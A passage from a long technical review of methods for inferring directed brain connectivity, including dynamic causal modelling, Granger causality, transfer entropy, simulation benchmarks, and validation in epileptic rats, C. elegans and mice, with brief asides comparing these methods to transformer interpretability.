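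A study that tests 15 of the 4,096 possible diagrams for four regions covers less than 0.4% of them and can only identify the best of those 15. If the true diagram has an arrow that all 15 lack, the comparison cannot reveal it, and the fitting may compensate by strengthening other arrows. The choice of regions also limits the result, because DCM for fMRI cannot compare models that contain different regions. Evidence that V5 influences pSTS therefore always depends on the analyst having included whatever else might drive both.

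Testing all 4,096 diagrams could also leave even the best one with a low probability. Suppose all have equal prior probability and one has a log evidence 3 units above each of the rest. With two models, this lead gave a probability of 95%. With 4,096 it gives about 0.5%, because the small probabilities of the other 4,095 add up. Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, therefore recommend comparing groups of models that share a feature. Half of the 4,096 diagrams contain the arrow from region 1 to region 2. If adding that arrow always raises the log evidence by 3, the half that contains it has a combined probability of 95%, so analysts can be fairly confident about the arrow even if no single diagram reaches 0.05%.

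Computing time is a less serious obstacle than it once was. Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, describe a shortcut that fits only the fullest model, with every arrow present, and derives the evidence for all the smaller ones from that fit. Later, *Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling* reported fitting all 65,536 models in a set individually for each of ten datasets, but noted that little was known about the best way to search such a set. No search strategy can correct for a fullest model that omits an important region or misdescribes the blood response, because every smaller model has the same error.

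### The exchange of 2012 and 2013

Lohmann, Erfurth, Müller and Turner began the dispute with *Critical comments on dynamic causal modelling* (2012). They objected to the explosion in the number of possible models, questioned whether the selection procedure was valid and argued that DCM lacked proper validation. Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan defended the method in *Model selection and gobbledygook* (2013), and Breakspear published a separate comment. Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues answered both in *Response to commentaries on our paper* (2013) and called the debate "long overdue".

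Other brain-imaging researchers kept arguing about which side was right, and Poldrack (2013) published one such argument in *A discussion of causal inference on fMRI data*. Tal Yarkoni, a critic of DCM, said the main result of Lohmann's simulations was that DCM could not reliably distinguish plausible families of models from wildly implausible ones. He asked why, in that case, anyone should trust it to choose between two plausible models, which should be harder.

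Micah Allen, who used DCM, recalled Friston answering that the standard comparison treats all models as equally likely beforehand, so an analyst who considers a model absurd should give it a lower prior probability. This is correct Bayesian reasoning, but if the prior has to rule out the absurd models, then the data did not, and a reader who doesn't share that prior has been given no reason to accept the winning model. Similarly, the argument that researchers are responsible for choosing a sensible set of models explains how to use DCM properly but doesn't show that the evidence can separate the models in the set.

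The two sides also disagreed about whether a model has to fit the data well. Free energy ranks models against one another, so the top-ranked model may still explain very little of the recording. Friston and colleagues, in a passage that Allen quoted, wrote that "a model with a poor fit can have more evidence" than one with a good fit. Their example was a recording of pure measurement noise, for which the best model contains no signal. Poldrack read the reply as saying that a model could explain 0.1% of the variance and still be acceptable if it ranked above the alternatives, and thought this "mathematically correct but scientifically wrongheaded".

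Both sides are right, but about different claims. The noise example proves that a model can fit closely and still be bad. But when a recording is full of signal and the best model explains almost none of it, most of what happened in those regions came from something the model lacks, which could also account for the arrows. Allen granted that Lohmann's side had a practical point, because the software could report the variance explained but users had no real guidelines on when to reject a model. He said that models typically explain 20–60% of the variance in suitable fMRI experiments, and 6–12% in one of his own, in which stimuli followed one another quickly. The review *Disentangling causal webs* later recommended checking the variance explained and including a null model, with every parameter of interest fixed at zero. These checks address much of the objection, although they set no threshold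 for rejecting a model.

Another argument concerned the blood response. In a small analysis, Daniel Handwerker had found that a modest, realistic difference in its late dip reversed the direction of influence that DCM estimated. Allen replied that an analyst can substitute a different model of the blood response and compare the evidence for each. Handwerker took this to mean that the default model might fail in practice, which gave little reason for confidence in the studies that had already used it. Allen's remedy works only if one of the alternative models is close to the true response.

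Defenders answered the demand for validation least well. They could cite animal tests, including one on epileptic rats, and studies in which DCM gave similar results when researchers repeated the experiment. But repeatability does not prove accuracy, since a method with a constant bias is also repeatable. Yarkoni also asked for tests of whether results survive small changes in arbitrary choices, such as where a region's boundary lies, and whether the models with the most evidence also predict new observations best. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte proposed a competition on simulated data whose true connections the contestants would not know, but warned that each method may win when its own equations generated the data.

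Allen also argued that Lohmann's paper contained factual errors about the post-hoc shortcut, but the main criticism does not depend on that shortcut. By the end of the exchange, DCM's developers had an answer to the computing problem and a consistent account of what free energy measures, but an outsider still could not tell from either how often DCM identifies a directed connection correctly.

### A test on simulated spiking neurons

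Kriegeskorte's warning applied to most of the existing evidence. *Evaluation of dynamic causal modelling and Bayesian model selection* (Thomas, 2023) reports that earlier simulation tests had generated their data from equations of exactly the form that DCM then fitted, which probably made the method look better than it is. It also reports that none of those tests had included spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal.

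Thomas examined a version of DCM for electrical recordings such as EEG. It describes a patch of cortex with the Jansen–Rit model, in which pyramidal cells produce the output and two groups of interneurons, one excitatory and one inhibitory, feed back to them. The model tracks only the average voltage and firing rate of each group. In the original Jansen–Rit model, an S-shaped curve converts voltage into firing rate, so the rate levels off at a maximum. This type of analysis requires linear equations, so DCM replaces the curve with a straight line.

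The task resembled identifying how a drug works from its effect on brain waves. Thomas varied one of six parameters from half to twice its normal value, running 20 simulations at each setting. The selection procedure then had to pick the altered parameter from 11 rival models, each of which attributed the change to a different one. The data came from three sources:

- the linear equations that DCM itself uses
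- the same circuit with the S-shaped curve restored
- a network of 750 pyramidal cells and 750 inhibitory neurons that fired individual spikes

With linear data, the correct model was among the most likely in every case, although it often tied with others. Three of the parameters, including the couplings from pyramidal to inhibitory cells and back, occur in the equations only as a product. Doubling one has the same effect as doubling another, so no amount of data could separate them. The procedure did worse when the curve was restored, and with spiking neurons it identified none of the six parameters correctly.

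Thomas traced the failures to two simplifications. The first is replacing the circuit with a linear approximation. Strengthening the couplings in the original circuit turns its noisy output into a regular rhythm, but in the linear version the rhythm never appears, and beyond a certain strength the activity grows without limit. The second is leaving out spikes. A neuron's voltage resets after each spike, which changes the frequencies in the recording. Thomas isolated this effect in unconnected neurons and found that the errors grew with the firing rate.

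DCM did recover some information from the spiking network when the changed parameter was specified. Its estimates of the coupling from pyramidal to inhibitory cells tracked the true values with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match in order. The correlation was only 0.43 for the coupling from inhibitory to pyramidal cells. Even the better estimates were inaccurate in absolute terms. In one case, the true coupling was 75 and the estimate was 91. Thomas concluded that the method detects changes better than it measures strengths.

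This result is harsh but narrow. All 11 models had the same wiring and differed only in which property of a single local circuit had changed, so the test did not measure how often DCM infers a false directed connection between regions. Thomas also gave every parameter value equal prior probability, and acknowledged that more informative priors would probably have helped. On the other hand, the spiking network was as similar to the Jansen–Rit model as Thomas could make it, and a real brain is much less similar. DCM failed because slightly wrong equations did not lead to the right model, as the method assumes they will. The search did not cause the failure, since Thomas calculated the likelihoods over a wide range of values instead of climbing towards a single peak.

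### Later versions

DCM's developers have made it more flexible and much faster, though with some drawbacks. The original equation excludes random neural activity, so all brain activity in the model has to follow from the stimuli. In *Stochastic dynamic causal modelling of fMRI data*, Daunizeau, Stephan and Friston (2012) examined a version with random fluctuations, which they thought might make DCM more robust when the model is wrong.

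*Spectral DCM* applies the same idea to people resting in a scanner, with no stimulus. The equation becomes ẋ = Ax + v, where v stands for the fluctuations. The analyst fits the cross-spectral density of the signals rather than the recording moment by moment. The cross-spectral density describes how strongly each pair of signals varies together at each frequency, and it carries the same information as the correlations between the signals at every time lag. The fitted arrows are therefore the ones that best reproduce those correlations, and anything the correlations don't determine depends on the model's assumptions.

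One assumption is that the statistics of the fluctuations do not change during the recording. Another is that each region's fluctuations are independent of those in the other regions. Common input from a structure outside the model violates the second assumption. If the structure excites two regions at once, their fluctuations are correlated, and the fitting can account for the correlation only by adding or strengthening arrows. Conditional Granger causality has the same weakness when the recording omits the common source.

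*Regression DCM* can analyse hundreds of regions in minutes because it gives up the strict separation between hidden activity and recorded signal. Novelli and colleagues consider it closer to fitting an autoregression, the type of model behind Granger causality. Scaling DCM to a system with hundreds of parts in this way therefore removes most of what distinguished it from the forecasting methods.

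In 2026, Fales and colleagues returned to the question of which parameters a recording can determine. They replaced the four blood-flow equations with a fixed response curve, which made the model simple enough for them to derive conditions under which the data determine the parameters uniquely. They believe nobody had done this for DCM before. They also replaced the bell-curve approximation with sampling, which explores the whole range of parameter values that fit the data. A similar approach with the full blood-flow equations had taken about 46 hours to draw 20,000 samples. However, the simpler model does not account for regional differences in blood flow, the source of Handwerker's reversed arrow.

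*A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) separately tests whether a model can produce data like the recording, whether its parameters can be recovered, and whether the interpretation drawn from them is stable. The 2012 exchange tended to run these questions together. The paper first uses simulations with a known answer to estimate how often each check gives a false alarm, then applies the checks to recordings of seizures and responses to stimuli. A model of brain responses could pass the first check and fail the others, as in the V5 example, where both models matched the activity while the motion continued but one had the wrong wiring.

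Hillebrandt and colleagues (2014) applied DCM to those two regions, V5 and pSTS, using data from volunteers who watched shapes that either moved at random or seemed to interact socially. The model with the most evidence had connections in both directions between the regions, and the social scenes changed every connection. The results were consistent across sessions and hemispheres. Fales and colleagues object that the 2014 paper did not directly report the uncertainty of the individual estimates, and that choosing each volunteer's regions by where activity peaked could bias the couplings. They reanalysed the task in 100 people, about a quarter of whom overlapped with the earlier data release, and used the same region boundaries for everyone. They report consistent estimates for the parameters related to the experimental inputs, B and C in the original equation. This is a narrower claim than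 confirming the fixed couplings in A, which make up the wiring diagram.

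## Tests on simulated recordings with known connections

Nobody knows the true couplings in a volunteer's brain, so researchers also test connectivity methods on simulated recordings. They choose a set of connections, use equations to simulate activity travelling along them, and distort the result as an instrument would, for example by adding noise or keeping only occasional samples. They then apply the method to the distorted recording alone and compare the estimated connections with the ones they chose, the *ground truth*. Thomas's test of DCM on spiking neurons followed this design.

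Three scores are commonly used to compare a method's output with the known connections. The *hit rate* is the share of real connections that the method reports, the *false-alarm rate* is the share of absent connections that it reports, and *precision* is the share of reported connections that are real. A method can do well on the first two and badly on precision. For example, a network of 512 neurons has 261,632 possible directed connections. If 1% of them exist, about 2,600 are real. A method that finds all of these with a false-alarm rate of only 1% also reports about 2,600 connections that don't exist, so its precision is about 50%.

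### The dispute over Stokes and Purdon

In 2017 Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon published *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis from a neuroscience perspective*, which used simulations to argue that Granger causality often misleads neuroscientists. They examined the econometrician John Geweke's version, which measures how strongly one signal influences another at each frequency. It appeals to neuroscientists because brain activity contains many rhythms.

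Their first simulation had three nodes that resonated at 40, 10 and 50 Hz. Node 1 drove node 2, and node 2 drove node 3. The data came from an autoregression with three past steps, the kind of model that Granger causality assumes, and there was no hidden node. The usual calculation still gave poor estimates. Stokes's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, had already described spurious peaks and valleys and even negative values, which make no sense for a measure that cannot fall below zero.

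The problem came from fitting two separate regressions, one with the suspected cause (the full model) and one without it (the reduced model). Three past steps are enough for the full model. But when the analyst leaves out node 1, its influence remains in the other two nodes' signals, and no finite number of their past steps can capture it exactly, so a reduced model with three steps gives a biased estimate. Using 20 steps makes the reduced model more accurate, but the full model then has 180 weights to estimate instead of 27, and the estimates vary widely from one recording to the next.

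Two groups replied that analysts could already avoid this problem by fitting the full model once and deriving the reduced model from it. One way is to use a *state-space model*, which summarises the past in a few hidden variables instead of a fixed number of steps. In *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017) generated 100 recordings from the three-node system. Fitting the two models separately reproduced the bias with three past steps and the large variability with 20. The state-space estimates closely followed the true values along both real connections and were negligible from node 3 to node 1, where no connection existed.

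Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, repeated the test on 10,000 recordings of 500 time points each and also got good results. A slight upward bias remained, because random error can only raise the estimate when the true value is zero. Analysts can correct for this by comparing the estimate with results from shuffled data. They also pointed out that their own software, which Stokes and Purdon had misdescribed, already used a single fit and had more than 3,500 downloads.

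*In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al* (Stokes and Purdon, 2017) accepted the correction. Stokes and Purdon regretted their statement about the software and said they had not known of the state-space papers, two of which appeared after they first submitted their own in October 2014. They added that many analysts still used separate fits, probably without knowing the risk, and Faes and colleagues also called the practice common. The estimation fault has a remedy, but it may still affect published results that relied on separate fits.

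Stokes and Purdon's other objection was about what Granger causality means. In a second simulation, one node resonated at 50 Hz and drove another. When they changed the receiving node's own resonance from 10 to 30 to 50 Hz, its activity differed greatly, but Granger causality was identical in all three cases.

A simple system shows why. Let X be random noise with variance 1, drawn afresh at each step, and let

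Yₜ = a Yₜ₋₁ + Xₜ₋₁ + noise,

where the noise also has variance 1. Forecasting Y from its own past leaves an error variance of 2, and adding X's past reduces it to 1. Granger causality is therefore ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the value of a. Yet a matters a great deal to Y. If a is 0, raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit for a single step. If a is 0.9, the effect fades slowly and adds up to ten units over time.

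Faes and colleagues thought this independence from the receiver "absolutely reasonable". They interpret a closely related measure, directed coherence, as the share of the receiver's power at each frequency that comes from the transmitter. In the example, X accounts for half of Y's variance whether a is 0 or 0.9. An analyst who wants the amount of power from the transmitter can multiply this share by the receiver's total power, which gives 1 in the first case and about 5.3 in the second. When Faes and colleagues did this for the simulated nodes, the results showed the differences that Granger causality had not shown.

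Barnett and colleagues answered that Stokes and Purdon were asking for a mechanism, which is what DCM tries to find, whereas Granger causality measures "directed information flow". Stokes and Purdon asked how anyone could interpret such a flow. They wrote that neuroscientists usually want to explain an observed effect and will tend to read the flow as a mechanism, whatever its formal definition. They also argued that a Granger causality value is hard to understand without the fitted model, which many papers do not publish. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, called this a misunderstanding. They argued that the fitted model is a generic way to approximate transfer entropy, much as a regression line lies behind a correlation, and does not represent any physical mechanism.

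Everyone agrees on how the measure behaves, so better software cannot settle this part of the dispute. The behaviour is harmless if the analyst only wants to know whether X helps to predict Y. But it can mislead an analyst who ranks connections by Granger causality to find the largest effects, because two connections whose total effects differ tenfold can have the same Granger causality. Stokes and Purdon were right to worry about that use, and the remedy from Faes and colleagues works only if the analyst also looks at the receiver's activity.

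In their letter to the journal, *Misunderstandings regarding the application of Granger causality in neuroscience* (2017), Barnett, Barrett and Seth said that neural data had other, more serious problems, including measurement noise, sampling rates, and two that Stokes and Purdon had also mentioned, outside influences and changes in the signals' statistics over time. None of these caused difficulty in the three-node simulation, which was unusually favorable to Granger causality.

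### Simulated brain scans

A simulation of fMRI has to include the slow blood response as well as the noise and sampling rate of a scanner. Smith and colleagues published the best-known comparison of connectivity methods on simulated fMRI in 2011. *NetSim*, a web page from their group at Oxford, the FMRIB Analysis Group, summarises the results and provides the data. They ran 28 simulations with 50 simulated volunteers, varying the network, the length and type of scan, and the flaws in the data. The four simplest simulations had 5, 10, 15 and 50 regions and none of the added flaws, according to *Initial Validation for the Estimation of Resting-State fMRI Effective Connectivity*, which reused them.

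| Type of method | How well it did |
|---|---|
| Partial correlation and regularised inverse covariance | Found many of the real connections in good-quality data |
| Several Bayes net methods | Found many of the real connections in good-quality data |
| Methods based on higher-order statistics | Less sensitive |
| Lag-based methods, including Granger causality | Performed "very poorly" |

Partial correlation measures how strongly two regions vary together after accounting for all the others. Regularised inverse covariance is a version of it that copes better with many regions, and Bayes net methods search for a diagram of dependencies that fits the data. Partial correlation succeeded at finding which regions are connected, but it doesn't use the order of events, so it doesn't show which region drives the other. Direction was harder to recover. Smith and colleagues found only Patel's τ, an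 index based on how often each region is active without the other, "reasonably successful" at this.

Smith and colleagues also found "extremely" serious damage to the results when the region boundaries did not match the simulated regions, presumably because each recorded signal then mixed activity from several of them. They warned against taking boundaries from a standard anatomical atlas. The same problem could arise wherever an analyst has to decide which measurements to combine into one unit.

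The poor result for Granger causality is strong evidence against using it on ordinary fMRI data, but it doesn't show that the method fails on every kind of recording. Scanners typically take an image every second or so, whereas signals pass between brain regions in milliseconds. Granger causality relies on causes coming before effects, and images taken that far apart contain little information about which activity came first.

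### Recordings slower than the signal

Slow sampling can both hide real connections and create false ones. In the chain from the section on Granger causality, X drives Z after one step and Z drives Y after another, with fresh noise added each time. If the instrument records only every second step, the value of Z that drives each recorded Y falls between samples, as does the value of X that drives each recorded Z, so the analysis misses both real connections. But X still predicts Y two steps later, and conditioning on the recorded values of Z no longer removes this dependence. The analysis therefore reports a false direct connection from X to Y, with a transfer entropy of 0.29 bits, even though all three variables were measured without error.

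Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of sampling artifacts on the Granger causality analysis for topology extraction*, found related problems when they simulated two neurons with a single connection between them. When they sampled every 0.5 milliseconds for 1,000 seconds, Granger causality was 0.00083 in the true direction and 0.00001 in the other, so the true direction was clear. As they lengthened the interval, the value rose and fell repeatedly and almost vanished at some intervals, even though the connection had not changed. Very fast sampling did not solve the problem, because Granger causality shrinks in proportion to the interval as the interval approaches zero. The driving neuron has little time to affect its target in such a short step.

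Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, derived an exact solution for two continuous signals with a fixed delay between them. Once the sampling interval exceeds the delay, Granger causality falls exponentially. A real influence becomes undetectable at some intervals, called "black spots", while at "sweet spots" discarding some samples makes it easier to detect. They advise choosing a sampling rate that suits the system's known time scales. An analyst who does not know the signal delays cannot follow this advice with much confidence, and a single null result may reflect only a poor choice of interval.

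### Measurement noise and slowly fading activity

Measurement noise can make an influence seem to run backwards. If X changes slowly and drives Y, but the instrument records X with a lot of error, Y's past contains information about X that the recording of X lacks. Adding Y's past therefore improves the prediction of X, so Granger causality from Y to X is above zero even though Y has no effect on X.

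Friston and colleagues' simulations (see the section on DCM) show this in a more realistic circuit. They simulated two patches of cortex, each containing four groups of neurons, with only a forward connection from the first patch to the second. They sampled the activity 256 times a second and raised the measurement noise in both channels from almost nothing. When the noise reached about a seventh of the amplitude of the random fluctuations driving the circuit, the forward estimate began to fall and a false backward influence appeared. More data would not have helped, because they calculated these values directly from the equations, which gives the same result as an unlimited recording.

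A false backward influence also appeared with very little noise when the neurons responded more strongly to their input. The stronger response made some patterns of activity fade slowly, and the autoregression could not account for effects lasting longer than its 16 past samples, about 63 milliseconds. Adding samples helps less as the system approaches instability, because the number needed grows without limit. Friston and colleagues avoided the problem with a nonparametric method, which derives Granger causality from the signals' frequencies without fitting an autoregression. With this method, no false backward influence appeared, but it too failed once there was enough measurement noise.

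Friston and colleagues describe the damaging noise levels as high for typical electrical recordings, especially those from electrodes inside the brain. Their findings about noise are therefore more a reason to distrust poor recordings than to reject every analysis of electrical data. The slow patterns are more worrying, because Friston and colleagues expect them to be common in biological systems and an analyst could get the direction wrong even with a clean recording.

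### False connections in recurrent networks

Even a clean recording of every neuron may not be enough to identify connections correctly. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that the methods tend to report too many connections when neurons feed back on one another so strongly that their activity becomes highly correlated. According to Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), this bias persists however much data the analyst collects.

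The cause is a mismatch between how the network works and the model the analyst fits to it. Suppose neuron A excites B and B excites C. A and C will then vary together, and an accurate model attributes this to the route through B. If the model is slightly wrong about how B responds, that route can't explain all of the correlation between A and C, and the fit adds a direct connection that doesn't exist. Strong feedback correlates many pairs of neurons through indirect routes, so even a small error in the model can produce many false connections. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) calls some mismatch inevitable in practice. It also equates strong recurrence with highly correlated variables, which suggests that a network without loops could have the same problem if its parts are correlated enough.

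Granger causality needs both a complete recording and a suitable model to identify direct causes. An analyst can check whether the recording includes every neuron, but has no comparable way to confirm that the model describes the neurons accurately enough.

Das and Fiete propose suppressing the network's activity with a simple input and recording while it is still far from its usual state. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), they think that simple correlations from such data could give better results than sophisticated algorithms applied to ordinary activity. The idea is encouraging, but it requires disturbing the network, which an analyst with only a stored recording cannot do.

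### A simulated neuronal culture

Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, tested how much the accuracy of transfer entropy depends on a network's activity. They simulated 512 neurons, four-fifths of them excitatory, growing in a dish divided into 64 small squares joined by narrow channels. They varied the average length of the axons, the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to others, from 0.3 to 3 mm. Short axons produced a highly *modular* network, in which more than half of the connections stayed within a square, compared with 16% for the longest axons. About 1% of the possible connections existed with short axons and 4% with the longest.

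For each length, Barjuan and colleagues simulated 200 seconds of activity at dozens of combinations of excitatory strength and background noise. They then used generalised transfer entropy, a version designed for spiking neurons, to score every ordered pair. They kept pairs scoring at least one, two or three standard deviations above the average. The table gives the best results for the lowest and highest of these thresholds.

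| Average axon length | Hit rate, lenient | Hit rate, strict | Precision, lenient | Precision, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 90% | 74% | 16% | 43% |
| 0.7 mm | 87% | 62% | 19% | 47% |
| 1.5 mm | 77% | 43% | 23% | 53% |
| 3.0 mm | 66% | 26% | 22% | 48% |

Each figure is the highest from any combination of excitation and noise, and the best hit rate and best precision may come from different combinations. Even so, only about half of the reported connections were real at the strict threshold, and fewer than one in four at the lenient one. These scores are much better than chance. In the networks with the shortest axons, random guessing would give a precision of 1%, against 43% for transfer entropy. A biologist could use such a map to choose which connections to test first, but it would be unwise to treat any one reported connection as established.

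Accuracy was generally best when the activity was neither fully synchronised nor mostly random. When nearly all the neurons fire together in a burst, direct and indirect influences look much the same, and when background noise triggers most of the spikes, there is little influence to detect. Accuracy was highest roughly when the network's overall level of activity was most varied. Experimenters can measure that variety without knowing the wiring, so it could help them, but the match was weak in the most modular networks.

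Networks with short axons had a higher hit rate than those with long axons, but slightly lower precision at the lenient threshold. Barjuan and colleagues suggest that long axons create more indirect routes, which make direct connections harder to pick out. The method also reported too many two-way connections under every condition, even when the activity was more favourable.

Because the inferred connections change with the level of excitation or noise, a difference between maps from two recordings may reflect a change in activity with no change in the wiring. The choice of threshold can also distort a map. The strict threshold gave too many connections when axons were short and, on average, too few when they were 1.5 or 3 mm long. In a real culture, an experimenter would not know which of these errors to correct.

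Barjuan and colleagues used one neuron model and one inference method. They expect their general conclusions to hold for others but did not test this. A different method might achieve better precision, and the figures in the table do not establish a limit on transfer entropy in every system.

### What simulation cannot show

Success in a simulation is weaker evidence than failure. If a method gives false connections when the signals are clean and the recording is complete, an analyst has good reason to expect errors in a messier system with the same features. A good score shows only that the method works when the system resembles the simulation. The state-space calculation recovered the three-node network because that network was an autoregression, and DCM did well because its test data were generated from its own equations.

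Researchers can make their tests fairer, but the results still depend on the simulator. The 2019 study *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* reused Smith and colleagues' simulator, added feedback loops and wiring based on macaque brains, and tuned each method on separate data. The study still treated the realism of any simulator as open to question, so it also applied its two new methods to real scans. Real scans don't rely on a simulator's equations, but their true connections are unknown.

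Simulation studies also tend to score a method against the wiring, which does not always match influence. A connection may carry almost nothing during the recording, perhaps because the neuron that sends the signal rarely fires. A method that leaves it out is penalized for a miss, although it may have described the activity correctly. To test a claim about influence during a particular recording, researchers would have to rerun the simulation with the connection cut or the sender's activity changed, and measure the effect on the receiver. A transformer's wiring is already known, so a high score for recovering connections would not show that a method can tell which ones carried the tester's note to the answer.

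## Tests on working systems: animals, a computer chip and evolved circuits

To test a method on a working system, an experimenter has to establish the true influences independently. In an animal, this means implanting electrodes or stimulating neurons. In a computer chip or an artificially evolved circuit, the experimenter can work out those influences from the design.

### Epileptic rats

The animal test that DCM's defenders could cite in 2012 was *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI* (David, Guillemain and colleagues, 2008). It examined whether Granger causality and DCM could identify the source of rats' seizures from brain scans. The rats came from a strain with absence seizures, in which the animal stops moving while its brain produces a regular pattern of electrical spikes and waves. The seizures last about 20 seconds and recur every minute or so when the rat is resting. Earlier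 electrode recordings had traced them to the part of the somatosensory cortex that processes touch around the mouth.

The researchers scanned six rats while electrodes on the skull recorded when seizures occurred. They analysed the somatosensory cortex, the thalamus and the striatum, a deeper region that may help control seizures. For comparison, they implanted electrodes in the same three regions of five other rats. On average, the first spike of each wave peaked in the cortex 5.5 milliseconds before it did in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before it did in the striatum, although in one rat the thalamus came first. A separate measure, based on how the signals synchronised, also indicated that the cortex was driving the other two regions.

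When David and colleagues applied Granger causality directly to the scans, it wrongly identified the striatum as the source. The error came from the blood-volume response that the scans measured, which had a half-width of 21 seconds in the cortex, 7 in the thalamus and 8.5 in the striatum. The cortex became active first, but its blood signal was so slow that the striatum's earlier signal helped to predict it.

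David and colleagues then estimated each region's blood response and used it to infer neural activity from the scans. When they repeated the Granger calculation on this inferred activity, it identified the cortex as the source.

| Pair of regions | Granger causality on the scans | After removing the blood response | Synchronisation between electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum | Striatum drives cortex | Cortex drives striatum | Cortex drives striatum |
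| Cortex and thalamus | No clear direction | Cortex drives thalamus | Cortex drives thalamus |
| Striatum and thalamus | Striatum drives thalamus | Striatum drives thalamus | No clear direction |

The correction fixed the main result but left one arrow, from the striatum to the thalamus, that the electrode recordings did not support. That arrow was barely statistically significant. The pattern also varied from rat to rat and was clear only for the group as a whole.

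David and colleagues used DCM to compare 15 models, five for each possible source. When they pooled the five models for each source, the cortex had the most evidence as the source in every rat. In two rats the single best model had the striatum as the source, but in one of them its lead was too small to count as strong evidence.

A 2009 commentary, *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, treated the experiment as a validation of DCM. It said that theoretical concerns about Granger causality had led to DCM's invention, and that some of these concerns were now "empirical facts". This criticism is fair for Granger causality applied directly to scans. But the same calculation found the right source once the blood response was removed, so the experiment is better evidence against ignoring blood flow than against forecasting methods in general.

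The test was also easy for DCM, because every model had signals spreading one way from a single source. DCM only had to choose among three regions, so a random guess would have been right a third of the time. David and colleagues also gave DCM the seizure times from the skull electrodes. The implanted electrodes were an imperfect check, since they were in different rats and the experimenters still had to infer influence from the order and synchrony of signals. An intervention, unpublished at the time, gave better evidence about the source. Other researchers had applied tetrodotoxin, a toxin that blocks nerve signals, to that part of the cortex, and the seizures stopped.

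### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger intervention test in the worm *C. elegans*. The researchers modified worms so that a beam of light could activate a single neuron while a microscope recorded activity throughout the head. They stimulated a different neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, in 113 worms. This gave them measurements for 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

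Randi and colleagues counted a pair as connected only if the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to rule out chance, given how many pairs they were testing. They found 1,310 such pairs, or 6%. They used a separate test to show that one neuron has no effect on another. Many pairs passed neither test, so they describe their count of connected pairs as a lower bound.

These are effective connections, which include indirect effects that pass through other neurons. The shortest wiring path between connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps.

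The wiring was a poor guide to how neurons influenced one another. Pairs with a direct synapse were more likely than others to show an effect, but a large fraction of them passed the test for having no effect. Some mismatch was to be expected, because a synapse count covers only the direct route between two neurons, whereas a stimulus can spread by any route. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network from its known wiring and compared the simulated responses with the real ones. The simulated response sizes were less accurate than simply predicting the average response for every pair. Fitting the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

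Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing chemicals that diffuse to other cells. Stimulating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, based on the wiring, should barely have responded. The responses were weak or absent in mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release. Randi and colleagues identified 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way. *TWISP*, a 2024 paper about the modified worm, describes another response that would have been hard to predict from the wiring. Stimulating a neuron called AIY activated another called AIM, although no direct synapse between them is known.

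A transformer has no such hidden channel, because its code specifies every route that information can take. But the worm also has synapses with no measurable effect, and similarly unused connections are common in transformers.

Randi and colleagues also recorded spontaneous activity in worms they were not stimulating and tried to predict which neurons' activity would be correlated. Synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly. The simulation built from the wiring did better, and the measured responses to stimulation did best.

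Despite this result, an analyst may be unable to recover the influences from the correlations, because different influences can produce the same correlations. Randi and colleagues add that correlations can reveal relations only among neurons that are active during the recording.

Their map also has limits. Repeating the same stimulus could produce responses of different sizes and even opposite signs. The modified worms crawled at only 0.02 mm per second under the experimental drug, compared with 0.15 mm per second for normal worms. Stimulating one neuron at a time can also miss an influence that depends on two neurons being active together, as in an AND gate.

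### Experiments and models since 2025

Newer experiments have begun to measure how influence changes with what the animal is doing. In the 2026 study *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making*, mice ran through a virtual-reality maze. The experimenters first identified neurons that encoded the task, then stimulated some of them individually during the task. The stimulated signals spread differently depending on the animal's choice. In 11 of 20 sessions, the experimenters stimulated the same neurons again right afterwards, with the screen dark. The wiring would hardly have changed in that time, so a consistent difference between the two sets of responses would be due to the animal's state.

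Researchers have also used the worm map to test models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a network model of the neurons that control forward and backward movement. The researchers stimulated the model's neurons one at a time and compared the resulting map with the one from Randi and colleagues. A model could reproduce the recorded activity through the wrong influences between neurons, and this comparison might detect the error.

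Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, tried to infer influences from recordings alone. They object that Granger causality assumes linear effects, whereas a neuron's response can level off or depend on its state, and that transfer entropy does not directly measure how much a small change in one neuron would change another. Their method estimates that quantity. It trains a neural network on successive snapshots of the worm's activity to learn which sequences are likely, then uses the network to calculate how each neuron's next state depends on every other neuron's current one. They proved that this gives the correct average effect if the worm's next state is a smooth function of its past states plus random noise.

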